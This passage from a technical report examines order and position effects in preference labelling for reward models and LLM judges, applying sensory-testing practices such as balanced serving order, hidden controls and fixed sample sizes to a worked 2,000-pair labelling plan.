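Order can also be tied to the person judging. Food researchers often divide consumers into preference segments, groups with similar likes and dislikes. *The Salt Flip*, a study of healthier recipes, grouped 163 people by their ratings of 12 foods and found three segments. One segment, of 52 people, gave average ratings between 4 and 6 on a nine-point scale, while the other two generally liked the foods. An overall average would have hidden this difference.

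In 2008 Hottenstein, Taylor and Carr warned that apparent consumer segments can be an artefact of serving order. Suppose everyone likes products A and B equally, but whichever comes first gets an extra point. Half the people taste A first and rate it 7 and B 6. The other half taste B first and give the reverse scores. Both products average 6.5, as they should, but a clustering program would find two equal groups, one that prefers A and one that prefers B.

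A developer who trains a separate reward model for each group of labellers could make the same mistake. If β is 1, the half of labellers who always see model A first will choose it over an equally good model B in about 73% of comparisons, and the half who always see it second will choose it in about 27%. A β of 0.1 would give 52.5% and 47.5%, a difference too small to create convincing groups. Randomising the order separately for every pair prevents the problem, because each labeller then sees model A in both positions. If the data already exist, the developer can check whether the order people saw predicts their group.

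### Reward models that read two responses

A reward model that scores each response separately gives a response the same score whichever position it appeared in. But some reward models, including many that generate written reasoning, take both responses as input and pick one. These models can learn to favour one position even if the training labels don't.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects a result from its earlier version. Kirin had trained a small evaluator on a language model's internal states to predict which of two replies a person preferred. The earlier version reported 95.2% accuracy, but every test pair had the preferred reply first. In a new test on 8,552 pairs, accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. On about three-quarters of pairs, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first in both orders.

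For each pair, Kirin separated the evaluator's score into a part that depends on the replies and a part that depends on their order. If *s*(*c*, *r*) is the score with the preferred reply first and *s*(*r*, *c*) the score with it second, these are

$$\text{content}=\frac{s(c,r)-s(r,c)}{2},\qquad \text{order}=\frac{s(c,r)+s(r,c)}{2}$$

The content part alone was right on 64.7% of pairs. Choosing from a single random order would have been right on only 57.1%, so averaging the scores recovered information that the separate verdicts had lost.

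The result is more surprising because the evaluator saw the replies in random order during training. The table shows its progress over five passes through the training data, and the last column gives the average order part.

| Training pass | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy, both orders averaged | Lean towards first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
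| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

Random order gives a model no lasting reason to favour a position, and the lean had almost disappeared by the fourth pass. But the lean was large in earlier passes, and testing in a fixed order led Kirin to report the most biased version as the best. An early check missed the lean because it only measured whether the scores in the two orders moved in opposite directions, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect that correlation.

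Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in RRM-7B, a published judge that reasons before choosing. On PPE-IFEval, a benchmark of responses to precise instructions, it scored 75.8% with the responses in one order and 29.6% with the order reversed. When the order was random, it scored 51.0%, hardly better than guessing.

A 46-point gap also means that the better response was in the same position in at least 73% of the benchmark's pairs. If it had come first in half the pairs, swapping every pair would have left a judge's accuracy roughly unchanged, however biased the judge was. A small gap on a balanced benchmark is therefore no evidence that a judge ignores order.

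### Training a judge to ignore order

The simplest remedy for order effects is to show the responses in random order during training. Xu and colleagues did this for Rubric-ARM, a judge that writes a list of criteria before comparing responses. Its scores on PPE-IFEval differed by less than one point between the two orders. Random order may not fully explain this small gap, because the gap was less than four points for an earlier judge of the same kind, trained without reinforcement learning.

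A stricter approach rewards the judge only when it is right in both orders. A judge that always chooses the first response earns half the available rewards under the usual rule but none under this one. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several approaches using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 22,000 synthetic pairs. These are the results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark with known right answers.

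| Training | Right in both orders | Verdict changed with order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Reward only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Training on both orders made almost no difference compared with using one random order, but the stricter reward removed about a fifth of the remaining flips. The stricter reward did not improve accuracy, which averaged 58.3% over the two orders, compared with 58.8% under the ordinary reward. The judge was also wrong in both orders more often, on about 27% of pairs instead of 24%.

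If a developer kept only the pairs with the same verdict in both orders, the stricter reward would let them keep 71% of pairs instead of 63%. About 38% of those verdicts would be wrong with either reward.

Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a judge that scores each response separately. It scored the better response higher on 53.8% of pairs and gave equal scores on 9.4%. The 53.8% isn't directly comparable with the pairwise judge's 43.9%, because a judge that scores separately can't change its verdict with the order. Counting each tie as half right gives 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average accuracy. With ties counted the same way, separate scoring reached about 71.9% at 70 billion parameters, compared with 72.6% for the pairwise judge.

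Separate scoring therefore removed the position effect with little or no loss of accuracy here, though it made judges less accurate on the near-identical research proposals discussed earlier. Kirin's results also suggest that the loss can be small: a network that read both replies together was right on 65.6% of pairs, and one that scored them separately was right on 64.9%. The first network's final score was its raw score in one order minus its raw score in the other, so swapping the replies changed only the sign of the score. A developer can do the same with any pairwise reward model that gives a numerical score, but it requires running the model twice.

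### Removing position information from a reward model

Researchers can also edit a reward model after training. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this on five reward models that score one response at a time. Such models can't favour the first of two responses, but they can be sensitive to order within the prompt. On questions with four listed options, the models' accuracy depended on where the correct option was.

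A reward model represents its input as a long list of numbers, called a vector, before calculating a score. The researchers averaged the vectors for answers in one position, subtracted the average for answers in other positions, and scaled the result to length 1. The resulting vector **p** points in the direction associated with that position. They then removed this direction from each input's vector **h**:

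$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The edit worked best on the oldest and most biased model. On maths questions, the standard deviation of that model's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 percentage points to 4.3. The standard deviation fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 for a small Qwen-based model, and didn't improve for a stronger Llama-based model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

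This method suits a reward model whose input contains position information. It can't remove a false reward for a source whose responses always came second, because the reward model has learned to reward that source's style. The developer would have to correct the labels or add a position term when fitting the scores.

### What happens when labels are swapped

Wu measured how reward models respond to labelling errors in general. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a randomly chosen share of 160,800 training pairs from the public Anthropic dataset used for the choice-blindness study. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on pairs that kept their original labels.

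The reward margin is the preferred response's average lead over the rejected one. Swapping 16.3% of labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy barely changed at first. For the smaller model, swapping 10% of labels reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped.

The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this contrast. If the better response should win with probability *p* and a share *s* of labels are swapped, it appears to win with probability

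$$(1-s)p+s(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{2}+(1-2s)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For close pairs, swapping a share *s* of the labels multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores by 1 − 2*s*, so the gap should halve at 25%, which is between Wu's two results. The better response still wins more often than not until half the labels are swapped. Accuracy counts only which response scores higher, so it can stay almost the same while the gap shrinks sharply.

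Besides halving the margin, the swaps changed which responses scored higher. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and with 30% swapped it ranked 20% differently, though some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs. The correlation between reward and length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30%, so the scores depended more on length. A halved margin would do little harm by itself, since a developer could lower λ to compensate, but lowering λ would also strengthen the preference for length.

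### Why random swaps are an imperfect stand-in

For close pairs, Wu's swap rates can be converted into equivalent position biases. Random order multiplies a gap by 1 − *D*² and random label swaps multiply it by 1 − 2*s*, so the two match when *s* is *D*²/2. A swap rate of 16.3% is equivalent to a judge that chooses the first of two equal responses 79% of the time, and 32.6% to one that does so 90% of the time. Some LLM judges are that biased on some tasks. A human position bias with a β of 0.1 is equivalent to swapping about one label in 800.

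Random swapping reverses labels on clear and difficult pairs equally often, whereas a position effect rarely changes the label on a clear pair. Random swapping also doesn't favour any source, so it can't reproduce the false reward that arises when one source always comes second.

Wu partly addressed the first difference by swapping 30% of the labels, chosen by margin. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while swapping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. If this result holds generally, it is a concern because position effects are also concentrated in close pairs.

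But the result is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping all the labels on pairs with a gap of 0.2 changes the better response's win rate from 55% to 45%. With a gap of 2, it falls from 88% to 12%, which should distort the reward model far more. Wu argues that close pairs contribute most to what the reward model learns. That is true when the labels are correct, because close pairs then produce larger adjustments, but a swapped label on a clear pair produces the largest adjustment. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

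Targeted swapping also corrupts more labels than a position effect does when the order is random. It reversed every label on the closest pairs, whereas a judge that decided all those pairs by position would mislabel only about half of them. That adds noise without consistently teaching the wrong preference.

### How much is known about trained policies?

Wu also tested whether corrupted reward models choose worse responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest from samples of up to 64. Wu then scored the selected responses with the reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the selected responses scored no better than randomly chosen ones, even though the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the samples grew. A developer watching only those scores would think that selection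 was working.

Wu describes this as policy degradation, but the experiment did not train a policy and tested only how reward models select from a fixed set of responses. The result at 50% is unsurprising, because swapping half of the labels at random removes all information about which response is better.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* trained a policy to summarise posts, using labels from the smallest of the three judges it compared, which had a strong position effect. The researchers averaged the judge's probabilities from the two orders, trained a reward model on the results and used it to train the policy. People preferred this policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the labels came from the largest judge.

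A strong position effect therefore doesn't prevent useful training when the developer averages both orders. But the researchers did not train a policy without averaging, so their results don't show how much harm the averaging prevented. The three-point difference between the labellers could also come from the larger labeller's better judgment.

Xu and colleagues also used both orders in training. For DPO, they kept only pairs that got the same verdict in both orders. For GRPO, they compared each new response with a reference response to the same prompt and averaged the two verdicts, so a new response received 0, ½ or 1. If they had always shown the new response first, the position effect would have raised the rewards of the whole group, and GRPO would have subtracted most of that shared increase. The greater danger in this setup is losing the training signal. A judge that always chooses the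 first response gives every new response the same reward, 1 in that fixed order or ½ when the orders are averaged, so the policy can't learn from these rewards.

The policy trained with Rubric-ARM averaged 55.4 across tests of instruction following and general helpfulness, compared with 52.3 for a policy trained with another judge and 46.8 for the starting model. The two judges differ in much more than their sensitivity to order, so we can't tell from this comparison how the position effect influenced the policy.

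## Which sensory-testing practices should a preference-labelling project adopt?

A labelling project should use neutral codes, balanced orders, hidden control pairs and a sample size fixed in advance, for both people and LLM judges. Warm-up items and session limits are useful only for people. Some rules are easier to follow with an LLM judge than with tasters. For example, ASTM advises testing only one pair of products at a time, so that one pair can't influence judgments of the next. Few labelling projects could afford to hire a new person for every pair, but an LLM judge can see each pair in a fresh call.

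| Practice | For labellers | For LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | New codes for every pair | New codes in every prompt |
| Balanced order | Half see each order | Both orders, in separate calls |
| One question at a time | Overall preference first | One call per criterion |
| Warm-ups | Training, then unscored pairs in each session | None |
| Session limits | About half an hour | None |
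| Control pairs | Identical pairs and clear pairs | Clear pairs and equally good rewrites |
| Repeats | A few, in a later session | A sample, with order and wording varied too |
| Sample size | Count people as well as judgments | Count pairs instead of calls |

### Codes and serving order

ASTM recommends labelling samples with random three-digit numbers. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2007), a standard for tests such as judging which of two soups is saltier, recommends using different numbers for each assessor. If assessors favour a particular number, changing the codes keeps it from always helping the same sample. In Padolsey's tests, neutral codes reduced LLM judges' preference for the second response but often didn't remove it, so developers still need to balance the order in which responses appear.

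Codes also hide what the sample is. *Quantitative Sensory Analysis* (Lawless, 2013) gives the example of a taster who receives "Pizza # 357" without being told that it is new or low in fat. A labelling project should likewise hide the model's name and show both responses in the same font and at the same speed. It should standardise formatting, such as bullet points, only if labellers are not meant to judge formatting.

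The order of responses needs balancing for human raters too. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate pairs of AI responses, either as text or as speech. The two responses came one after the other, in counterbalanced order. Participants rated the second about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between text and speech. This effect may differ when both responses are on screen together.

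ASTM prefers to present both samples at once and usually lets people taste them again. Rereading text is even easier than retasting, but people can lose track of which item the question refers to. In *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, Naderi, Möller and Cutler (2021) asked workers to rate clip B against clip A, and some who replayed the clips rated A against B instead. The researchers then switched to a single player that always played the clips in sequence. For text, a simple precaution is to put each answer button directly below its response.

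### One question at a time

ASTM advises against asking anything after the preference question, except for open comments, because people's first answer may influence later ones. If a project needs more detail, ESN recommends asking the overall question before specific ones. HelpSteer2-Preference asked the specific questions first, which may have encouraged labellers to choose the response they had rated higher.

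The best evidence for asking about each criterion separately comes from LLM judges, whose score for a criterion usually depended on its position in the list. A separate call for each criterion avoids this. If that costs too much, the developer can randomise the order and average several calls. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of averaging on the order of the score options in a rubric. Random orders worked about as well as perfectly balanced ones, and for judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

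### Warm-ups and session limits

The first sample in a tasting often gets an unusual score, so Compusense's *Design Good Tests* recommends starting each set with a sample that nobody scores. The International Telecommunication Union's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) similarly recommends discarding the scores from about five presentations at the start of the first session and about three at the start of each later session. It also recommends limiting sessions to half an hour.

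A half-hour session seems reasonable for reading too. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, people took an average of 79 seconds per text pair, or about 26 minutes for 20 pairs. They got faster as they went, but their ratings did not drift up or down. This suggests that a session of that length is safe, and a longer one might be too.

Language models don't need rest or palate cleansers between items, and with separate calls they judge every item as a first item. It is uncertain how worked examples in the prompt, a possible substitute for warm-ups, affect position bias. Adding two examples reduced the bias in the rubric experiments by Xu and colleagues, but Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* that examples made verdicts depend more on position.

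Reading also differs from tasting because responses can be very long. For audio tests, ITU recommends clips of about ten seconds, since listeners' scores for longer clips can depend too much on the beginning and end. A developer can't shorten a 1,000-word answer that drastically without changing what people are judging. A project would do better to limit the reading time per session than the number of pairs, and to record how long each judgment took.

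### Hidden references and other controls

Audio engineers include hidden controls to check whether listeners can hear the differences they are supposed to judge. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) describes a test called MUSHRA, in which a listener hears an original recording and scores up to 12 versions of it from 0 to 100. One version is a hidden copy of the original, and at least two others are "anchors", which normally have the high frequencies removed.

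ITU excludes listeners who score the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of items, or who score the better anchor above 90 on more than 15% of items. But if more than a quarter of listeners score the anchor above 90 on one item, the problem may be the item, and ITU advises against excluding anyone based on that item.

Most chatbot requests have no perfect answer to serve as the hidden original. Anchors are easier to adapt because a developer can add an obvious error to a good response and pair the two versions. A labeller who often prefers the flawed version is probably not reading carefully.

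ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996) describes a method closer to a preference judgment. A listener hears the original and a processed version of a recording in random order, then rates the second against the first from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The researcher reverses the sign when the original came second, so that a positive score always means the listener rated the processed version as better.

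Naderi and colleagues ran this test online and added trials in which both clips were identical. They rejected submissions from workers who did not rate these clips "about the same". In one experiment, 726 of 1,044 submissions passed this check and two others, on headphones and background noise. In another, the results from three groups of workers correlated at about 0.94. Their correlation with laboratory results from the early 1990s was only 0.17, which the researchers attribute to flaws in the laboratory test.

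People who run taste tests would object to rejecting participants for reporting a preference between identical samples, because most people do. Rejecting labellers for this is fairer with text, since an attentive labeller can see that two responses are the same.

The standards also differ on who should judge. ITU recommends experienced listeners for MUSHRA, whereas ASTM excludes trained tasters from preference tests. But MUSHRA measures how much worse a recording is than the original, while a preference test measures what customers like. A labelling project may need programmers to judge code and ordinary users to judge tone. In either case, it should exclude people for failing clear checks, but not for having unusual preferences.

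### A thousand calls are not a thousand consumers

Calling one model 1,000 times samples the same judge repeatedly, unlike a preference test with 1,000 consumers, which samples 1,000 people's tastes. More calls average out the randomness in the model's answers but don't remove its biases. In the study by Feng and colleagues, two identical calls to Qwen3.6-27B had a 35% chance of disagreeing at temperature 1 and a 0.6% chance at temperature 0, but the measured effect of rewording the prompt was nearly five times as large at temperature 0.

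Whether to repeat the same prompt or change the order depends on the judge. Feng and colleagues divided the disagreement between verdicts by cause. Randomness between calls accounted for 76% of the disagreement for Qwen and 88% for GPT-OSS, while order was the largest source for Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Repeating pairs with the same person doesn't replace adding more labellers, because people differ from each other and can remember an earlier answer. Broukhim and colleagues found that one person's ratings of text responses had a reliability of only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised it to 0.74. A few repeated pairs are still useful for checking a labeller's consistency.

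The number of labellers needed also depends on whether the analysis accounts for the same people judging many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for this raised the best number of labellers per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

### Fixing the sample size in advance

Before a test, ASTM has testers choose the smallest preference they want to detect and the risks of error they will accept. Detecting a 60:40 split in an expected direction takes 158 people, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false positive. Smaller preferences require many more judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the approximation

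$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. A 56% win rate therefore needs about 731 judgments. The constant corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting a preference in either direction, with the same 5% risk of a false positive.

The accepted error risks should depend on the purpose of the test. To support a claim that one product is better, ASTM usually accepts a 5% risk of finding a preference that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing a real one. For a claim that two products are equally liked, it reverses the figures. A developer who wants to replace a model with a cheaper one should also use the reversed figures, because missing a real preference is then the more serious mistake.

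The ITU allows audio tests to stop as soon as the result is significant, but developers should not copy this without a statistical correction. Checking after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first significant result raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. This mistake is especially tempting with LLM calls because running another batch is so easy.

### Both orders or twice as many pairs?

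As noted earlier, a developer who only wants to compare two models usually does better to judge new pairs. How much better depends on how often two verdicts on the same pair disagree. Suppose a developer can afford *N* judgments, the models are evenly matched, and a single verdict has variance σ². Judging *N* pairs once each, in random order, gives an average win rate with variance σ²/*N*. The alternative is to judge *N*/2 pairs in both orders. If the two verdicts on a pair disagree with probability *F*, their correlation is 1 − 2*F*, and the variance is

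$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,[1+(1-2F)]=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\times 2(1-F)$$

Using both orders is therefore more precise only if the verdicts disagree more than half the time.

| Example | Disagreement | Variance with both orders, relative to twice as many pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average LLM judge on MT-Bench | 10% | 1.80 |
| Two human labellers | 37% | 1.26 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 on lightly edited stories | 66% | 0.68 |

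The figure for people comes from the 63% agreement that Broukhim and colleagues cite for an earlier set of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Here, two people would each see the pair in a different order.

New pairs aren't free, though. If producing one costs *c* times as much as a judgment, both orders become the better choice when

$$c > \frac{1-2F}{F}$$

With 10% disagreement, a new pair would have to cost more than eight judgments, but with 37% it would only have to cost more than 0.7 judgments. At 79 seconds per pair and the $12 an hour that Broukhim and colleagues paid, a human judgment costs about 26 cents, so the threshold at 37% disagreement is about 18 cents. Two model responses often cost less than that, but writing a good prompt may cost more.

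Experiments with emotion labels also favour spreading the labelling budget over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared labelling many items a few times with labelling fewer items more often. Labelling more items did better at all 15 budget levels, and significantly better at 14. The second extra label on an item improved predictions only about a third to two-fifths as much as the first. Preferences may behave differently, but the general argument for diminishing returns applies to them too.

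Adding more preference pairs helps only if the pairs are good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a starting set barely improved a reward model, while adding carefully selected pairs improved it steadily.

Judging both orders is still better when the supply of pairs is fixed or each pair's own label matters. With an LLM judge, the developer can save further calls for the difficult pairs. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) found that repeating calls where scores varied most reduced the largest errors more than repeating every call equally often.

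### A project with 2,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 2,000 pairs of responses, each with one from an old model and one from a new model, and can't easily get more good prompts. The developer recruits 40 labellers and uses one LLM judge. The numbers below are one reasonable plan. The developer writes them all down, along with the rules for excluding people, before collecting any labels.

Two people judge each pair, one in each order. This gives 4,000 judgments, or 100 per labeller. Software assigns the pairs at random, but each labeller sees the new model's response first in 50 pairs and second in the other 50. Every response gets a random code. The labeller answers a single question, "Which response is better?", by choosing one of the responses or "no preference".

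Each labeller also judges 20 control pairs:

- Five pairs of identical responses, where the right answer is "no preference".
- Five clear pairs, in which one response is a copy of the other with an obvious error added.
- Ten repeats from an earlier session, five in the same order and five reversed.

After a training session, each person completes six sessions of 20 scored pairs, with two unscored warm-ups at the start of each. At 79 seconds per pair, a session takes about 29 minutes. The labelling takes about 116 hours in total and costs roughly $1,400 at $12 an hour. Long responses could easily double both the time and the cost.

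The developer excludes anyone who gets three or more of the ten identical and clear pairs wrong. A careful labeller who gets 5% of such pairs wrong has about a 1% chance of being excluded, while someone who clicks at random is almost certain to fail. Applying ITU's 15% limit to only ten pairs would exclude anyone with two or more mistakes, including about 9% of careful labellers. Replacements receive the same pairs in the same orders as the people they replace, so the design stays balanced.

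The LLM judge compares all 2,000 pairs in both orders, which takes 4,000 calls. For 200 of the pairs, the developer adds a second wording of the prompt and makes two calls for each combination of wording and order. These 1,200 extra calls let the developer separate the effects of wording, order and randomness. Another 400 calls cover 100 clear pairs and 100 pairs of equally good rewrites, each in both orders. The developer uses rewrites instead of identical texts because LLM judges recognise exact copies too easily. The total is 5,600 calls.

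For every judgment, the developer stores which response was in which slot, both codes, the labeller or model version, the wording, the session and trial number, the answer and the time taken. The table lists the checks to make before training.

| Check | When to act | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| How often each model came first, by task and labeller | The share differs from the plan | Correct the assignment and collect the missing judgments |
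| How often people chose the first response | More than 2 points from 50%, ignoring ties | Include a position term when fitting the reward model |
| The LLM judge's answers on clear pairs | Wrong in either order on more than 10 of 100 | Change the judge or the prompt |
| The LLM judge's answers on rewrites | Same position both times on more than 20 of 100 | Model the position effect or change the judge |
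| People's answers in the first and last sessions | More "no preference" answers or failed controls at the end | Shorten the sessions and replace the affected labels |
| Agreement between the LLM judge and people | Lower than between two labellers on the same task | Use human labels for that task |

The second check can detect a small position effect because each response comes first exactly once. If a fifth of the answers are "no preference", the share of choices that go to the first response has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. The margin would be wider if labellers differed greatly in how much they favour one position, but an imbalance like the 53.3% share for the second response in HelpSteer2-Preference would probably still be detectable.

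The repeated pairs can reveal order effects that cancel out overall. If labellers change their answers more often on reversed repeats than on repeats in the same order, position is influencing individual choices. With 200 repeats of each kind, the difference would have to be at least about 13 percentage points to show up reliably.

The project is also large enough to compare the two models. If each pair counts as one observation, the project has a 90% chance of detecting a win rate of 53.6% for the better model. Counting all 4,000 human judgments as independent would overstate the test's precision.

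### What datasets should publish about display order

Preference datasets don't always include enough information to check for position effects. Wang and colleagues, who released HelpSteer2-Preference, could not explain why the second response won more often. Broukhim and colleagues balanced the order of responses and recorded which came first and where each trial fell in the session, so they could estimate the effect directly.

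The order in which people saw the outputs also matters to researchers who reuse their votes. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) compares LLM judges' scores with human votes from public datasets such as AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena. It averages the LLM scores over both orders, but this can't remove a position effect from the human votes.

A dataset should include the order for every individual judgment and explain how the developer assigned it. Releasing only one combined label per pair hides the individual judgments and their order. When Wang and colleagues removed outlying answers and the pairs with the most disagreement, agreement between labellers rose from 0.49 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But filtering for agreement can't remove a position effect that all the labellers share.
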